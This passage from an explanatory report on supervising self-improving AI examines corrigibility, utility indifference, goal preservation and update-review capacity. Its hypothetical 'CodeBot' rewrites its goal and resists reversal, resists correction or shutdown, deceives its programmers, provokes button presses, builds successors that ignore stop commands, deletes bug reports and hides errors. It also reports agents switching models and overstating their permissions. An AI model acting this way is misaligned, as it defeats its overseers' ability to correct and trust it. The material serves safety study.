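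Moser and colleagues constructed this sequence to show what is possible and do not estimate how often it happens. It can happen without deception if the test misses part of what matters. To address this, they propose repeating the evaluation periodically with a longer time limit. If the gate gave CodeBot an hour for each job, the first update would lower its score from 10 to 9. They leave open how fast quality could fall if the system adapted to the timing of these longer tests.

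### When the system outgrows its tests

A system can also do well on its tests because it has become flexible enough to fit any results. The peer-reviewed paper *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies systems that can widen the range of answers they can give. It measures this range by its capacity, the largest number of examples for which the system could produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. A system with a capacity of at least 1,000 could fit some set of 1,000 examples perfectly even if the answers were random, so a perfect score on those examples would be no evidence that it had learned anything.

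They prove that a system can be guaranteed to learn from enough examples, whatever the data look like, only if all the versions it could reach, taken together, have a fixed ceiling on capacity. Capping each version separately is not enough, because many small ranges of answers can add up to an unlimited one.

Their proposed gate therefore has two conditions. It accepts an update only if the new version stays within a range of capacity K, fixed in advance, and if its error on separate validation examples falls far enough:

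new error ≤ old error − (2ε + τ)

Here ε allows for chance differences between the validation examples and the wider population, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having. With high probability, every accepted update lowers the true error by at least τ. The developer can reuse the same validation examples for many updates because ε covers every version within the range.

Under this rule, the improvements eventually run out. If the error starts at 30%, the best version within the range has 10% error, and τ is one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 20 updates. Scrivens's second requirement, that the gate keep accepting updates forever, is therefore too strong for a system with one fixed job, where each update has to bring a real gain.

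The cap is hard to use on a large model. Ignoring a constant factor, ε is roughly √(K/n), where n is the number of validation examples. With a capacity of 1,000, an ε of one percentage point would take about ten million examples. Large neural networks often learn well from much less data than such worst-case formulas require, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A system that exceeds the cap may still work, but without this guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the examples come from one unchanging source, whereas CodeBot's work changes from month to month. It concerns average error, so an update could pass while making a rare but serious failure more likely.

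Finally, the guarantee holds only while the gate stays in force. A system that scores higher by growing could gain from loosening the cap, and a second gate to protect the first would also need protection. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate impossible to edit, enforcing it from outside, or accepting changes to it only if they preserve the cap, but they do not claim to have solved the problem.

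## Would a system able to rewrite itself keep its goals and accept correction?

A system with enough access to its own code could remove its gate or rewrite its objective. The AI lab Irregular found that agents can replace the model they run on without being told to, according to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*. Long before any system could do this, researchers were asking whether one would choose to change its goals.

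The theory describes an idealised agent whose objective is a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. The agent takes whichever action has the highest expected number. An assistant like CodeBot has no such function written down, so the theorems apply to it only loosely.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

The best-known argument that an agent would keep its goals comes from Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He expected advanced AI systems of any design to have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. Such systems would try to improve themselves and would turn vague goals into a utility function. In a talk on the same ideas, Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he gives the example of a chess program that also has to play checkers, and so needs some way to weigh the two games before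 it can choose between them.

Omohundro concluded that almost all systems able to rewrite themselves would protect their utility functions from modification. Suppose CodeBot's only goal is to write working code, and someone proposes replacing it with the goal of writing short code. After the change, CodeBot would write short code that often fails. CodeBot evaluates the change by its current goal, so it rates the change badly, even though the changed version would rate it well.

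An agent of this kind can still change its goal if doing so serves its current one. For example, if it convincingly adopted a goal of never paying blackmailers, nobody would have much reason to blackmail it. The argument also covers only deliberate changes of goal, not reflection that gradually reorganises the agent's values.

### Rewriting only on proof

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine turns the same principle into a design rule. *Gödel Machines* describes its starting software as containing axioms, or basic assumptions, about the hardware, the software itself and the utility function. According to *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber's overview of the history of AI, the axioms also cover whatever the designers know about the environment.

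A part of the program called the proof searcher generates possible rewrites, each paired with a possible proof that the rewrite would increase utility. When the searcher finds a valid proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which can even replace the proof searcher itself.

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) quotes Schmidhuber's conclusion that before rewriting its utility function, the machine must likewise prove that the change is "useful according to the present utility function". Hibbard reaches a similar result for an agent that compares expected values instead of searching for proofs, assuming the agent modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain.

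The proof preserves whatever goal the designers wrote, including a bad one. If the utility function rewarded CodeBot for reducing the number of open bug reports, CodeBot might prove that deleting the reports was an improvement, then rewrite itself to delete them faster.

Today's self-improving agents work without such proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, relies on benchmark results. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, says that self-improving agents are moving from research prototypes to deployed systems.

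### Three agents with the same choice

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent that can modify itself keeps its goals. In the paper's model, each action both does something in the world and selects the utility function the agent will use at the next step. If the agent selects the one it already has, it does not modify itself.

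Each step earns a utility between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less. With a discount factor γ, a step that comes k steps from now counts γᵏ times as much as the present one. A steady utility of u per step therefore adds up to:

u + γu + γ²u + … = u / (1 − γ)

Suppose CodeBot's discount factor is 0.9 and honest work earns it a reward of 0.5 a step, for a discounted total of 5. It discovers that it can replace its goal with one that gives 1 at every step, whatever it does, for a total of 10. After the change it would have no reason to work and would idle, which is worth 0 by the original goal. The totals in the table start from the first step after the choice.

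| Type of agent | Expected total if it keeps the goal | Expected total if it rewrites the goal | What it does | Actual total by the original goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Rewrites the goal and idles | 0 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either | 5 or 0 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0 | Keeps the goal and works | 5 |

The hedonistic agent scores the future as its future self will score it, so it rates the rewrite twice as highly as honest work. Everitt and colleagues' own example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and can use it to submit a command that permanently sets its utility to 1. From then on, it only needs to stop anyone from reversing the change. At worst, such an agent would care only about surviving to keep its score and could be hard to stop. Everitt and colleagues warn that systems built to maximise utility at every step, as in reinforcement learning,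 have an incentive to modify themselves in this way.

The ignorant agent judges the future by its present goal but does not account for how a rewrite would change its behaviour. It expects to keep working as before whether or not it is rewritten, so it rates both options equally and may damage itself by accident. The coding agents that Liang and colleagues tested are similar in one respect. When they wrote notes about skipping confirmation, they probably did not predict how much those notes would change their later sessions.

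The realistic agent predicts that it would idle after the rewrite and scores that idling by its present goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with the best possible policy (its rule for choosing actions), every policy it later adopts will do equally well by the original goal. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster. Unlike Hibbard, Everitt and colleagues do not need to assume that the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain.

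The theorem covers only the situations that the agent reaches, so a new policy could perform poorly in others. It also does not rule out the agent corrupting its evidence. The chess player would leave its utility function alone, but it might alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. The theorem also requires the agent to know which of its actions would modify it and how.

### Agents that make small mistakes

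Everitt and colleagues' proof requires an agent that always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that the guarantee fails if the agent is even slightly imperfect. They consider a self-modifying agent whose plan at the start falls short of the best possible total by at most ε. By step t, the expected loss from then on can be as large as:

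min( ε / γᵗ⁻¹ , 1 / (1 − γ) )

The first term comes from discounting. A loss of δ that begins at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹ · δ at the start, so the agent may accept it if this discounted amount is no more than ε. The second term is the most that any agent could lose.

Suppose CodeBot can make errors of up to 0.1, and it could plan to work for 38 steps and then adopt the idle goal for good. When the change takes effect at step 39, CodeBot loses the value of 5 that honest work would still have earned. Discounted to the start, that loss is only 5 × 0.9³⁸, or about 0.09, which is within CodeBot's margin of error. A version that could not rewrite itself would face the choice again at step 39. Idling forever would then mean a loss of 5, far above the 0.1 limit, so it would keep working.

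With these figures, the limit on the loss rises from 0.1 at step 1 to 0.8 at step 21 and 6.8 at step 41. It reaches 10, the largest possible loss, at step 45. The limit rises faster for an agent that discounts the future more heavily.

Rare situations create a similar problem because the limit applies to the average loss. An agent with an error of 0.1 could adopt a policy that loses 9 in a situation with a 1% chance of arising, since this adds only 0.09 to the expected loss.

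Tětek and colleagues also examine agents that optimise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor. These errors reduce the utility the agent achieves, but the loss does not grow over time. The agent still takes the best action given its beliefs, so it has no reason to adopt a version of itself that it expects to do worse. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the utility function can reduce utility by at most 0.2 at any time step, and an error of 0.01 in its beliefs by at most about 1.65.

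These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would decline this far. They assume the agent can make any change at any time and no operator can correct it. The result also matters less if the designers actually care less about the distant future, but it is a serious problem if they added discounting only because long-term planning takes too much computation. Current models are certainly imperfect optimisers. For example, the 9-billion-weight model in Fan and colleagues' experiment submitted an edit that it had judged unfavourably.

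The version of CodeBot without self-modification keeps working because it makes the choice repeatedly, and an outside gate could supply that repeated choice. If the gate tested a planned change when it was due to take effect, the loss from the change would count in full. If the gate instead approved the whole plan at the start, using CodeBot's own discounted estimate, it would miss that loss.

### Why a guarded goal is hard to repair

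In the theorems, an agent succeeds if it keeps its original goal, but developers often get a goal wrong. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent would resist if its designers specified the utility function incorrectly and then tried to change it. If CodeBot's original goal is to reduce the number of open bug reports and it does this by deleting them, it will rate a repair that stops the deletions as a loss, for the same reason that it rejected the idle goal.

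A realistic agent would also interfere with its own learning. Some designers want an agent's utility function to change as the agent learns what people value. The realistic agent would evaluate those changes with its current function, so it would tend to rewrite itself to stop learning. It might also stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers its expected utility.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked how to build an agent without this resistance. Corrigibility is an agent's readiness to let its operators correct it, retrain it or shut it down. Their definition has four parts. A corrigible agent at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to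 correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents.

An agent can understand that its goal is a mistake and still resist correction. If it maximises U and learns that its programmers meant to give it U*, changing to U* still rates poorly under U. The agent therefore has an incentive to convince them that it already has the right goal. It might even pursue U* until it is powerful enough to prevent the change.

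Soares and colleagues argue that penalizing an agent for deception or for blocking a shutdown would only encourage it to look for ways to influence its programmers that the penalties do not cover. They compare this approach to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, when a better design would remove the cause of the burning.

Making an agent uncertain about its goal would not be enough to make it accept correction. Suppose an agent tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction and has to learn what satisfies them. Its programmers expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent might instead investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. It would still resist being switched off before it could drug people, because it is uncertain only about what satisfies them, not about whether satisfaction is the right goal.

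### How much should shutting down be worth?

To study corrigibility in a simpler form, Soares and colleagues consider an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a utility function for normal work, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. They want to combine them so that the agent meets five requirements:

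1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It creates new agents, including its own successors, only if they also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it pursues U_N.

The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Whether it works depends on the size of the reward for shutting down. Suppose CodeBot's normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. CodeBot can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but either change reduces the value of its work by 1. The table shows the expected value of each option.

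| Reward for shutting down | Do nothing about the button | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

CodeBot leaves the shutdown button alone when shutting down is worth as much to it as carrying on. If the reward for shutting down is too low, CodeBot gains by keeping people away from the button, and if it is too high, CodeBot gains by provoking them into pressing it, perhaps by doing deliberate harm.

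A fixed reward would not stay balanced for long. An agent that won the lottery could expect much more from continuing than from shutting down, and would then have a reason to protect itself. After a large loss, it would have a reason to seek shutdown.

### Utility indifference and its faults

*Utility indifference*, a technique that Stuart Armstrong developed, adjusts the reward automatically. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as an agent that preserves its off-switch even when it can modify itself, and that neither prevents nor causes its use. In Soares and colleagues' version, the agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does. Here a is the agent's first action, and f is a correction:

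f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

E stands for the expected value. The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second subtracts the utility it expects from the shutdown. Pressing and not pressing then have the same expected value, so the agent will not give up even a little utility to make a press more or less likely. The correction depends only on the first action, so it does not affect what the agent does after a press, when shutting down is still the best choice under U_S.

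This version meets the first requirement but fails the fourth. Suppose CodeBot starts a second agent to move a database overnight. Making that agent obey the stop command would take a little time and reduce the value of the work from 10 to 9.99. If someone presses the button and the second agent does not stop, U_S is −1,000 instead of 0. CodeBot then calculates the value of a press as follows:

- With a working stop command: 0 + (9.99 − 0) = 9.99
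- Without one: −1,000 + (10 − (−1,000)) = 10

CodeBot leaves out the stop command because the correction fully compensates it for the damage, and it would do so even if the penalty were a million. An agent that rewrites itself could likewise discard its own shutdown behaviour whenever the new version worked slightly better without it.

The other fault comes from the words "no press" in the formula. Before anyone presses the button, the agent acts exactly as if it were certain that nobody will. Suppose a fair coin toss is worth 10 for heads and 0 for tails. An agent that only watches expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected value given no press is now 10, so the agent builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't make heads more likely.

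A more capable agent could do this after every disappointment, arranging to be shut down in all but the best outcomes. If it could not reach the button, it might commit to doing damage after bad news so that people would press the button. It would also have a reason to remove anything that caused the button to be pressed after good news. This behavior violates the second and third requirements.

Soares and colleagues think reasoning differently about what would have happened if no one had pressed the button might fix the coin problem. They consider the stop-command problem harder because the compensation that causes it is central to the technique. Armstrong's original version avoids that problem, but his agent acts as if it had false beliefs and may take bad gambles. The fourth and fifth requirements also conflict, since maintaining the shutdown behaviour takes effort that the agent could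 put into U_N. An agent told to maintain it regardless of the effort required might use all its resources to check that it could still shut down.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that this goal avoids some dangerous incentives, and that the systems would not have to manipulate people into shutting them down, a concern Soares and colleagues had raised. The proposal is less helpful to a developer who wants to correct a system and keep using it.

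Soares and colleagues did not expect their equations to be used in real products, and doubted that the eventual solution would look much like them. Their paper shows that an agent that pursues a goal well will not necessarily accept correction, and that an agent can obey its shutdown button while building successors that do not.

### What a gate should block and let through

A gate has to stop a system from changing its own objective but still let developers change that objective. Who or what requests a change therefore matters as much as the change's test scores.

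| Proposed change | Requested by | What the gate should do |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the payment service after every configuration change | CodeBot | Test it as an ordinary update |
| Delete the rule that limits when CodeBot may save notes | CodeBot | Refuse it unless an operator approves, whatever the scores |
| Restore last month's version | An operator | Confirm the operator's identity and restore it, even if scores fall |
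| Replace a faulty reward signal | The developer | Confirm the developer's identity and test the result against the new objective |

A gate that keeps only the updates that score higher on the current objective can block corrections to that objective, because it evaluates a new goal by the old one, as the realistic agent does. Users in OpenAI's trial seemed to like the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, so a gate that relied on their ratings might have rejected the rollback.

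The record of who approved a change should be stored where the system cannot edit it. Liang and colleagues' agents usually recorded broader permissions than users had granted, so a note in CodeBot's memory saying that an engineer approved something is not good evidence of approval.

The gate should also check that operators can still correct CodeBot after each update. Its protected cases could include sessions in which an operator stops CodeBot halfway through a task, reverses one of its rules or tells it that its goal was wrong. The gate could replay these sessions after every update and confirm that any agent CodeBot starts also obeys the stop command. The Self-Healing Harness would need such cases added, because its scores measure only how reliably an agent does its job.

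Even a gate that did all this would only restrain the system. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build an agent that wants to resist its creators but cannot, because a sufficiently intelligent one might get past limits that seemed solid. They also say that simpler agents are easy to shut down, but that shutdown becomes difficult once an agent can consider disabling its shutdown code or talking people out of using it. A gate can stop the agent from changing that code, but persuasion is harder to block because the people who approve changes may have to rely partly on the agent's own explanation of their purpose.

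## Can people supervise updates as fast as the system learns?

A person who has to approve an update needs time to understand it. The following figures are invented, to show how the work adds up. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of CodeBot. Each copy proposes three updates per working day, and a reviewer takes five minutes to read a proposal and its test scores. If a reviewer can do this carefully for five hours, or 300 minutes, a day, the company needs:

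(1,000 agents × 3 proposals × 5 minutes) / 300 minutes = 50 reviewers

The time per proposal is the hardest of these figures to guess. A note about pnpm takes a few seconds to read, but an engineer who wants to know why a rule lowered the score on one protected case might need twenty minutes. The last column of the table assumes that an automatic gate has already rejected 46% of the proposals, as the Self-Healing Harness did.

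| Minutes per proposal | Reviewers needed for all proposals | Reviewers needed after the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 11 |
| 5 | 50 | 27 |
| 20 | 200 | 108 |

A company whose agents do the work of several hundred engineers may be able to afford fifty reviewers. But the number of reviewers needed rises in proportion to the number of agents, and starting another thousand agents is much easier than hiring another fifty reviewers. With only ten reviewers, the company could check 600 of the 3,000 daily proposals, and the backlog would grow by 2,400 a day. It would have to slow the learning, let most updates through unread, or cut the review time for each from five minutes to one.

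### Code review under the same pressure

Software companies already face this problem with code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company with several hundred engineers whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their productivity within a year. The officer chose to measure productivity by the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. The study used records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

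By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and it labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The table applies the percentages that He and colleagues report to a starting volume of 100 pull requests.

| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
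|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Human reviewers did more work in total, yet the number of changes that no person looked at rose ninefold. Automated review grew from 19% to 84% of pull requests. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting.

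It is unclear whether this did harm. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues are cautious about concluding that much of the human review had been unnecessary, because these measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that becomes hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects.

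Reviewing what an agent has learned is probably harder than reviewing code. A faulty pull request usually causes a failure that users or tests can detect, but a changed objective may cause no visible failure. Programmers can often work out what code will do by reading it. Nobody can do this with weights, and Liang and colleagues found that even narrowly worded notes led to unsafe actions. However, there may be less to review when an agent learns something. A new rule for CodeBot may be a single sentence, while the median pull request in April 2026 changed 61 lines.

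### Grouping updates into releases

Reviewers can save time by judging many updates together. If the company released CodeBot's accumulated updates once a month, its reviewers would make one decision instead of about 60,000, and could spend days testing the result. They would also see how the updates behave together, which a gate that tests one rule at a time can miss.

A large release makes faults harder to trace. Suppose a release contains 64 new notes and fails a test. Engineers can find the bad note in six rounds by removing half the notes, testing again and continuing to halve. This works only if one note causes the fault by itself, and OpenAI thought several changes had combined to make GPT-4o sycophantic. The method also doesn't work on a single round of training, because engineers cannot remove half of what the model learned.

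Commercial pressure and technical needs can also make release intervals very short. Besides Composer, Cursor trains Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. At that speed, Cursor could complete 12 to 16 rounds a day, with 25 to 33 million requests in each. Composer's five-hour cycle allows four or five rounds a day.

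Cursor has a technical reason to keep the cycle short. Its training method adjusts the model according to how users respond to the model's output. The calculation is valid only for output from the version being trained, so each update makes earlier data out of date. Jackson and colleagues add that training on older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. A longer cycle would therefore give reviewers more time but make this kind of learning less reliable.

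People cannot study a checkpoint closely in two hours, but they can study the reward that shapes all the checkpoints. Jain gives a simplified version of Tab's reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training favours staying silent when the user is less likely than that to accept. A reviewer can check that rule in a minute. The real reward is more complicated because it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and later edits elsewhere in the code. A readable reward can still have effects its designers did not expect, as Cursor discovered when Composer began to avoid risky edits.

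Release cycles may lengthen again as agents take on bigger jobs. Composer now gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and get feedback from users only once every few hours, or less often. They are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would mean more releases to check even if each version were updated less often.

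### Approving the procedure in advance

Reviewers who cannot judge every update can instead approve the procedure for making and testing updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows this for medical devices that contain AI. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that a manufacturer can describe future modifications in its first marketing application instead of submitting a new application for each one. Once the FDA authorises this *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer can make the described changes as long as it follows the plan. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

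Mondaq's *FDA's Final Guidance Provides Practical Approach for AI-Enabled Devices* divides a plan into three parts. The table applies them to a hypothetical program that examines head CT scans and moves those with possible bleeding to the top of the radiologist's list.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned and the reasons for them | Retrain up to four times a year on scans from new hospitals, and add support for one new scanner |
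| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change | Three radiologists label 2,000 scans that the program never trains on. A new version must find at least 95% of the bleeds overall and 93% on each type of scanner |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol deals with the risks | Training on the new scanner could make the program worse on older ones, so the protocol tests each type separately |

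Suppose a retrained version finds 96% of the bleeds overall but only 91% on the oldest scanner. The manufacturer cannot release it under the plan, even though the average has improved. A version that passes both tests can go to hospitals without another FDA decision. The manufacturer would need a new authorisation for the program to detect blocked blood vessels as well, because the plan covers only bleeding.

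The FDA reviews the plan once, however many versions follow. The approval is therefore only as reliable as the test protocol, and the manufacturer runs the tests itself. If few of the 2,000 scans are of children, a version that has become worse at reading children's scans could still pass. Reusing the same scans for years would also make a version more likely to pass only because it suits those scans.

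Such a plan is much harder to write for a general-purpose assistant. The manufacturer of the CT program can name the changes it expects and define success for each, but CodeBot's maker cannot predict what thousands of companies will teach CodeBot. The maker could still approve some types of update in advance. For example, it could let CodeBot save notes about package managers and file locations but require a person to review any note about confirmation, security or refusals. However, a program would have to sort the notes, and some notes that look like facts also work as instructions.

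### European rules for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The company that provides such a system must carry out a conformity assessment to check whether it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), the system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

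Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning. Changes do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. For example, a provider could document that it will retrain its recruitment software every month on hiring results and state how far the software's performance may change. Retraining within those limits would not need a new assessment, but using the software to decide whom to dismiss probably would.

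For systems that keep learning in use, Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if recruiters interview only the applicants whom the software ranks highly, it gets no evidence of how well the others would have done. An early mistake about one group of applicants may then never be discovered, and each round of retraining could reinforce it.

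These rules suit releases better than a steady stream of small updates. A thousand updates could together take a system out of compliance even if no single one did, and the three articles do not specify how much gradual change amounts to a substantial modification. For most types of high-risk system outside regulated products, the provider also carries out the assessment itself, so it decides which future changes to plan for and whether its tests are good enough. The FDA, by contrast, has to authorise a manufacturer's plan. A coding assistant like CodeBot would probably not count as high-risk.

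The EU has also postponed the main duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment software, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 15. Article 43 is in section 5, but the conformity assessment it requires checks the requirements in section 2, so there is little to assess until those apply.

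### Alarms that call for a person

A company can also let updates through and call a reviewer only when something seems wrong. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that regulators could require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of its tested state and to be retested automatically if it moves too far. Developers would also keep detailed logs of what the model learned, so that investigators could later work out how its behaviour had changed.

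To set a drift limit, a company first has to choose how to measure drift. CodeBot's maker might record whether the tested version helps, refuses or asks a question in response to each of 500 requests. Each day it could put the same requests to the current version and call a reviewer if more than ten of the decisions (2%) had changed. This count treats all changes alike, so CodeBot would trigger a review if it started asking about file names in eleven cases, but not if it only started writing malware in one. The company could give serious cases more weight, but it would have to know in advance which ones to include.

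False alarms use up the attention that the method is meant to save. Suppose the company tests all 1,000 copies daily, and the alarm goes off by mistake for 1% of them. Reviewers then face about ten false alarms a day. If each takes four hours to investigate, that is enough work for eight people. If one copy a day goes wrong and the alarm catches 90% of these, only about one alarm in twelve is real. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss alarms quickly. The company could raise the limit to get fewer false alarms, but it would then find real problems later.

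A daily test can also come too late for sudden changes like those Liang and colleagues saw after a single task. The logs would help identify the note responsible. They are less useful for changes to the weights, because a developer can record which conversations went into a round of training but not what the model learned from each.

Checking the model's internals might give earlier warning. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, look for *features*, patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts or behaviours. If they found 50 features that produced refusals, a program could check them after every batch of updates instead of trying thousands of harmful requests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls this "differential interpretability" because it tests whether a feature is still present after the latest updates.

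A missing feature might be a false alarm if the model had started refusing in another way, and an intact feature might no longer affect the output. The Oxford piece suggests designing models with a stable part that holds safety behaviour and a separate part that learns. The stable part would be easier to check, but developers would first have to make safe behaviour depend on it alone. The piece describes all these measures as undeveloped.

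### Forecasting what a system will become

Alarms detect changes after they happen, but *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) proposes predicting them. It argues that nobody can fully test a general-purpose system after every update if it learns separately from each user, and that evaluators should instead study its trajectory, meaning how its abilities and tendencies change with experience. A reviewer could then concentrate on the few copies that are likely to go wrong.

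The first step is to build a test environment in which the system can live through long simulated deployments. For CodeBot, the procedure might run as follows:

1. Evaluators start many copies of the tested version and give each a different series of tasks. Some series are fixed in advance, some come from simulated users who react to CodeBot's answers, and in others CodeBot chooses what to do next.
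2. Each copy receives feedback and learns from it in the same way as a deployed copy would, by saving notes, changing its weights or both.
3. After every 20 sessions, say, the evaluators pause the learning and measure what the copy can do and how it tends to behave, for example how often it refuses harmful requests.
4. They use the results to train a second model, called a predictive monitor. It receives a copy's current state and its upcoming tasks, and predicts the next measurements.

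After release, the monitor would forecast how each deployed copy was likely to change and how uncertain the forecast was. If it predicted that one company's CodeBot would soon stop asking for confirmation, a reviewer could inspect that CodeBot's notes before this happened. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an early example in which Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical model to predict how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up within a conversation. Forecasting over months of memory or changing weights would be much harder, and Pacchiardi and colleagues have not built such a monitor.

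The method assumes that two copies in nearly the same state will go on to behave in nearly the same way. In chaotic systems, such as the weather, tiny differences grow exponentially. If d₀ is the initial error in measuring the system's state, the error after t steps is roughly:

dₜ = d₀ · e^(λt)

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, sets how quickly the error grows. Suppose the monitor's estimate of CodeBot's state is off by 0.001, the error doubles every five sessions, and a forecast is useless once the error reaches 0.1. The forecast then lasts about 33 sessions. Measuring CodeBot's state ten times more precisely would extend it only to about 50 sessions. More testing therefore extends a forecast only a little, even if the evaluators know exactly how the system updates itself.

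Learning agents could plausibly behave like this. One task can determine whether CodeBot saves a note, and that note can affect hundreds of later tasks. Users then react to what CodeBot does, which changes what it learns next. Randomness in the model's output would not necessarily prevent this, because random systems can also magnify small differences. But Pacchiardi and colleagues present chaos as a possibility and have not measured it in any AI system. They point out that finding one pair of copies that diverge would demonstrate chaos, but failing to find one would not rule it out, however many copies were tested.

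Simulated deployments can also miss a bad outcome. A learning system may have several *attractors*, patterns of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves. Suppose one user in 10,000 gives CodeBot a series of tasks that leads it into a lasting habit of hiding errors. Evaluators who simulate 1,000 users have about a 90% chance of never seeing this. Among 100,000 real users, about ten would end up with a CodeBot that hides errors. An attacker could look for that series of tasks, and the habit would remain after the attacker had left. The system might also behave differently if it could tell that it was being tested.

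Pacchiardi and colleagues think developers may be able to design systems that are easier to forecast. One option is a *contractive* update rule, under which two copies that receive the same experience become more alike. If each session reduced the gap between them by 10%, 12% of it would remain after 20 sessions, so an early measurement error would matter less over time. The same property would make old lessons fade, which is a serious drawback for an assistant that should remember its user's preferences. Another option is to stop a system from accumulating experience beyond the period the monitor can forecast reliably. In the example above, CodeBot would have to stop learning after about 33 sessions until someone had tested it again. A circuit-breaker could also pause or reverse learning whenever the forecasts became too uncertain.

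These limits would tie the speed of learning to the evaluators' ability to predict its effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that adoption would be voluntary, and that competition may motivate some developers but not all.

### Who approves, and what they need to see

Someone still has to decide which types of update need approval and who can give it. A sensible policy is to give the people affected by an update a say in it. One user can approve a private note about pnpm. A rule that changes how a whole team's agents handle the payment service needs approval from the engineer responsible for that service. New weights affect every customer, and no single customer can judge them, so the developer has to decide, preferably with outside evaluators who can see the results.

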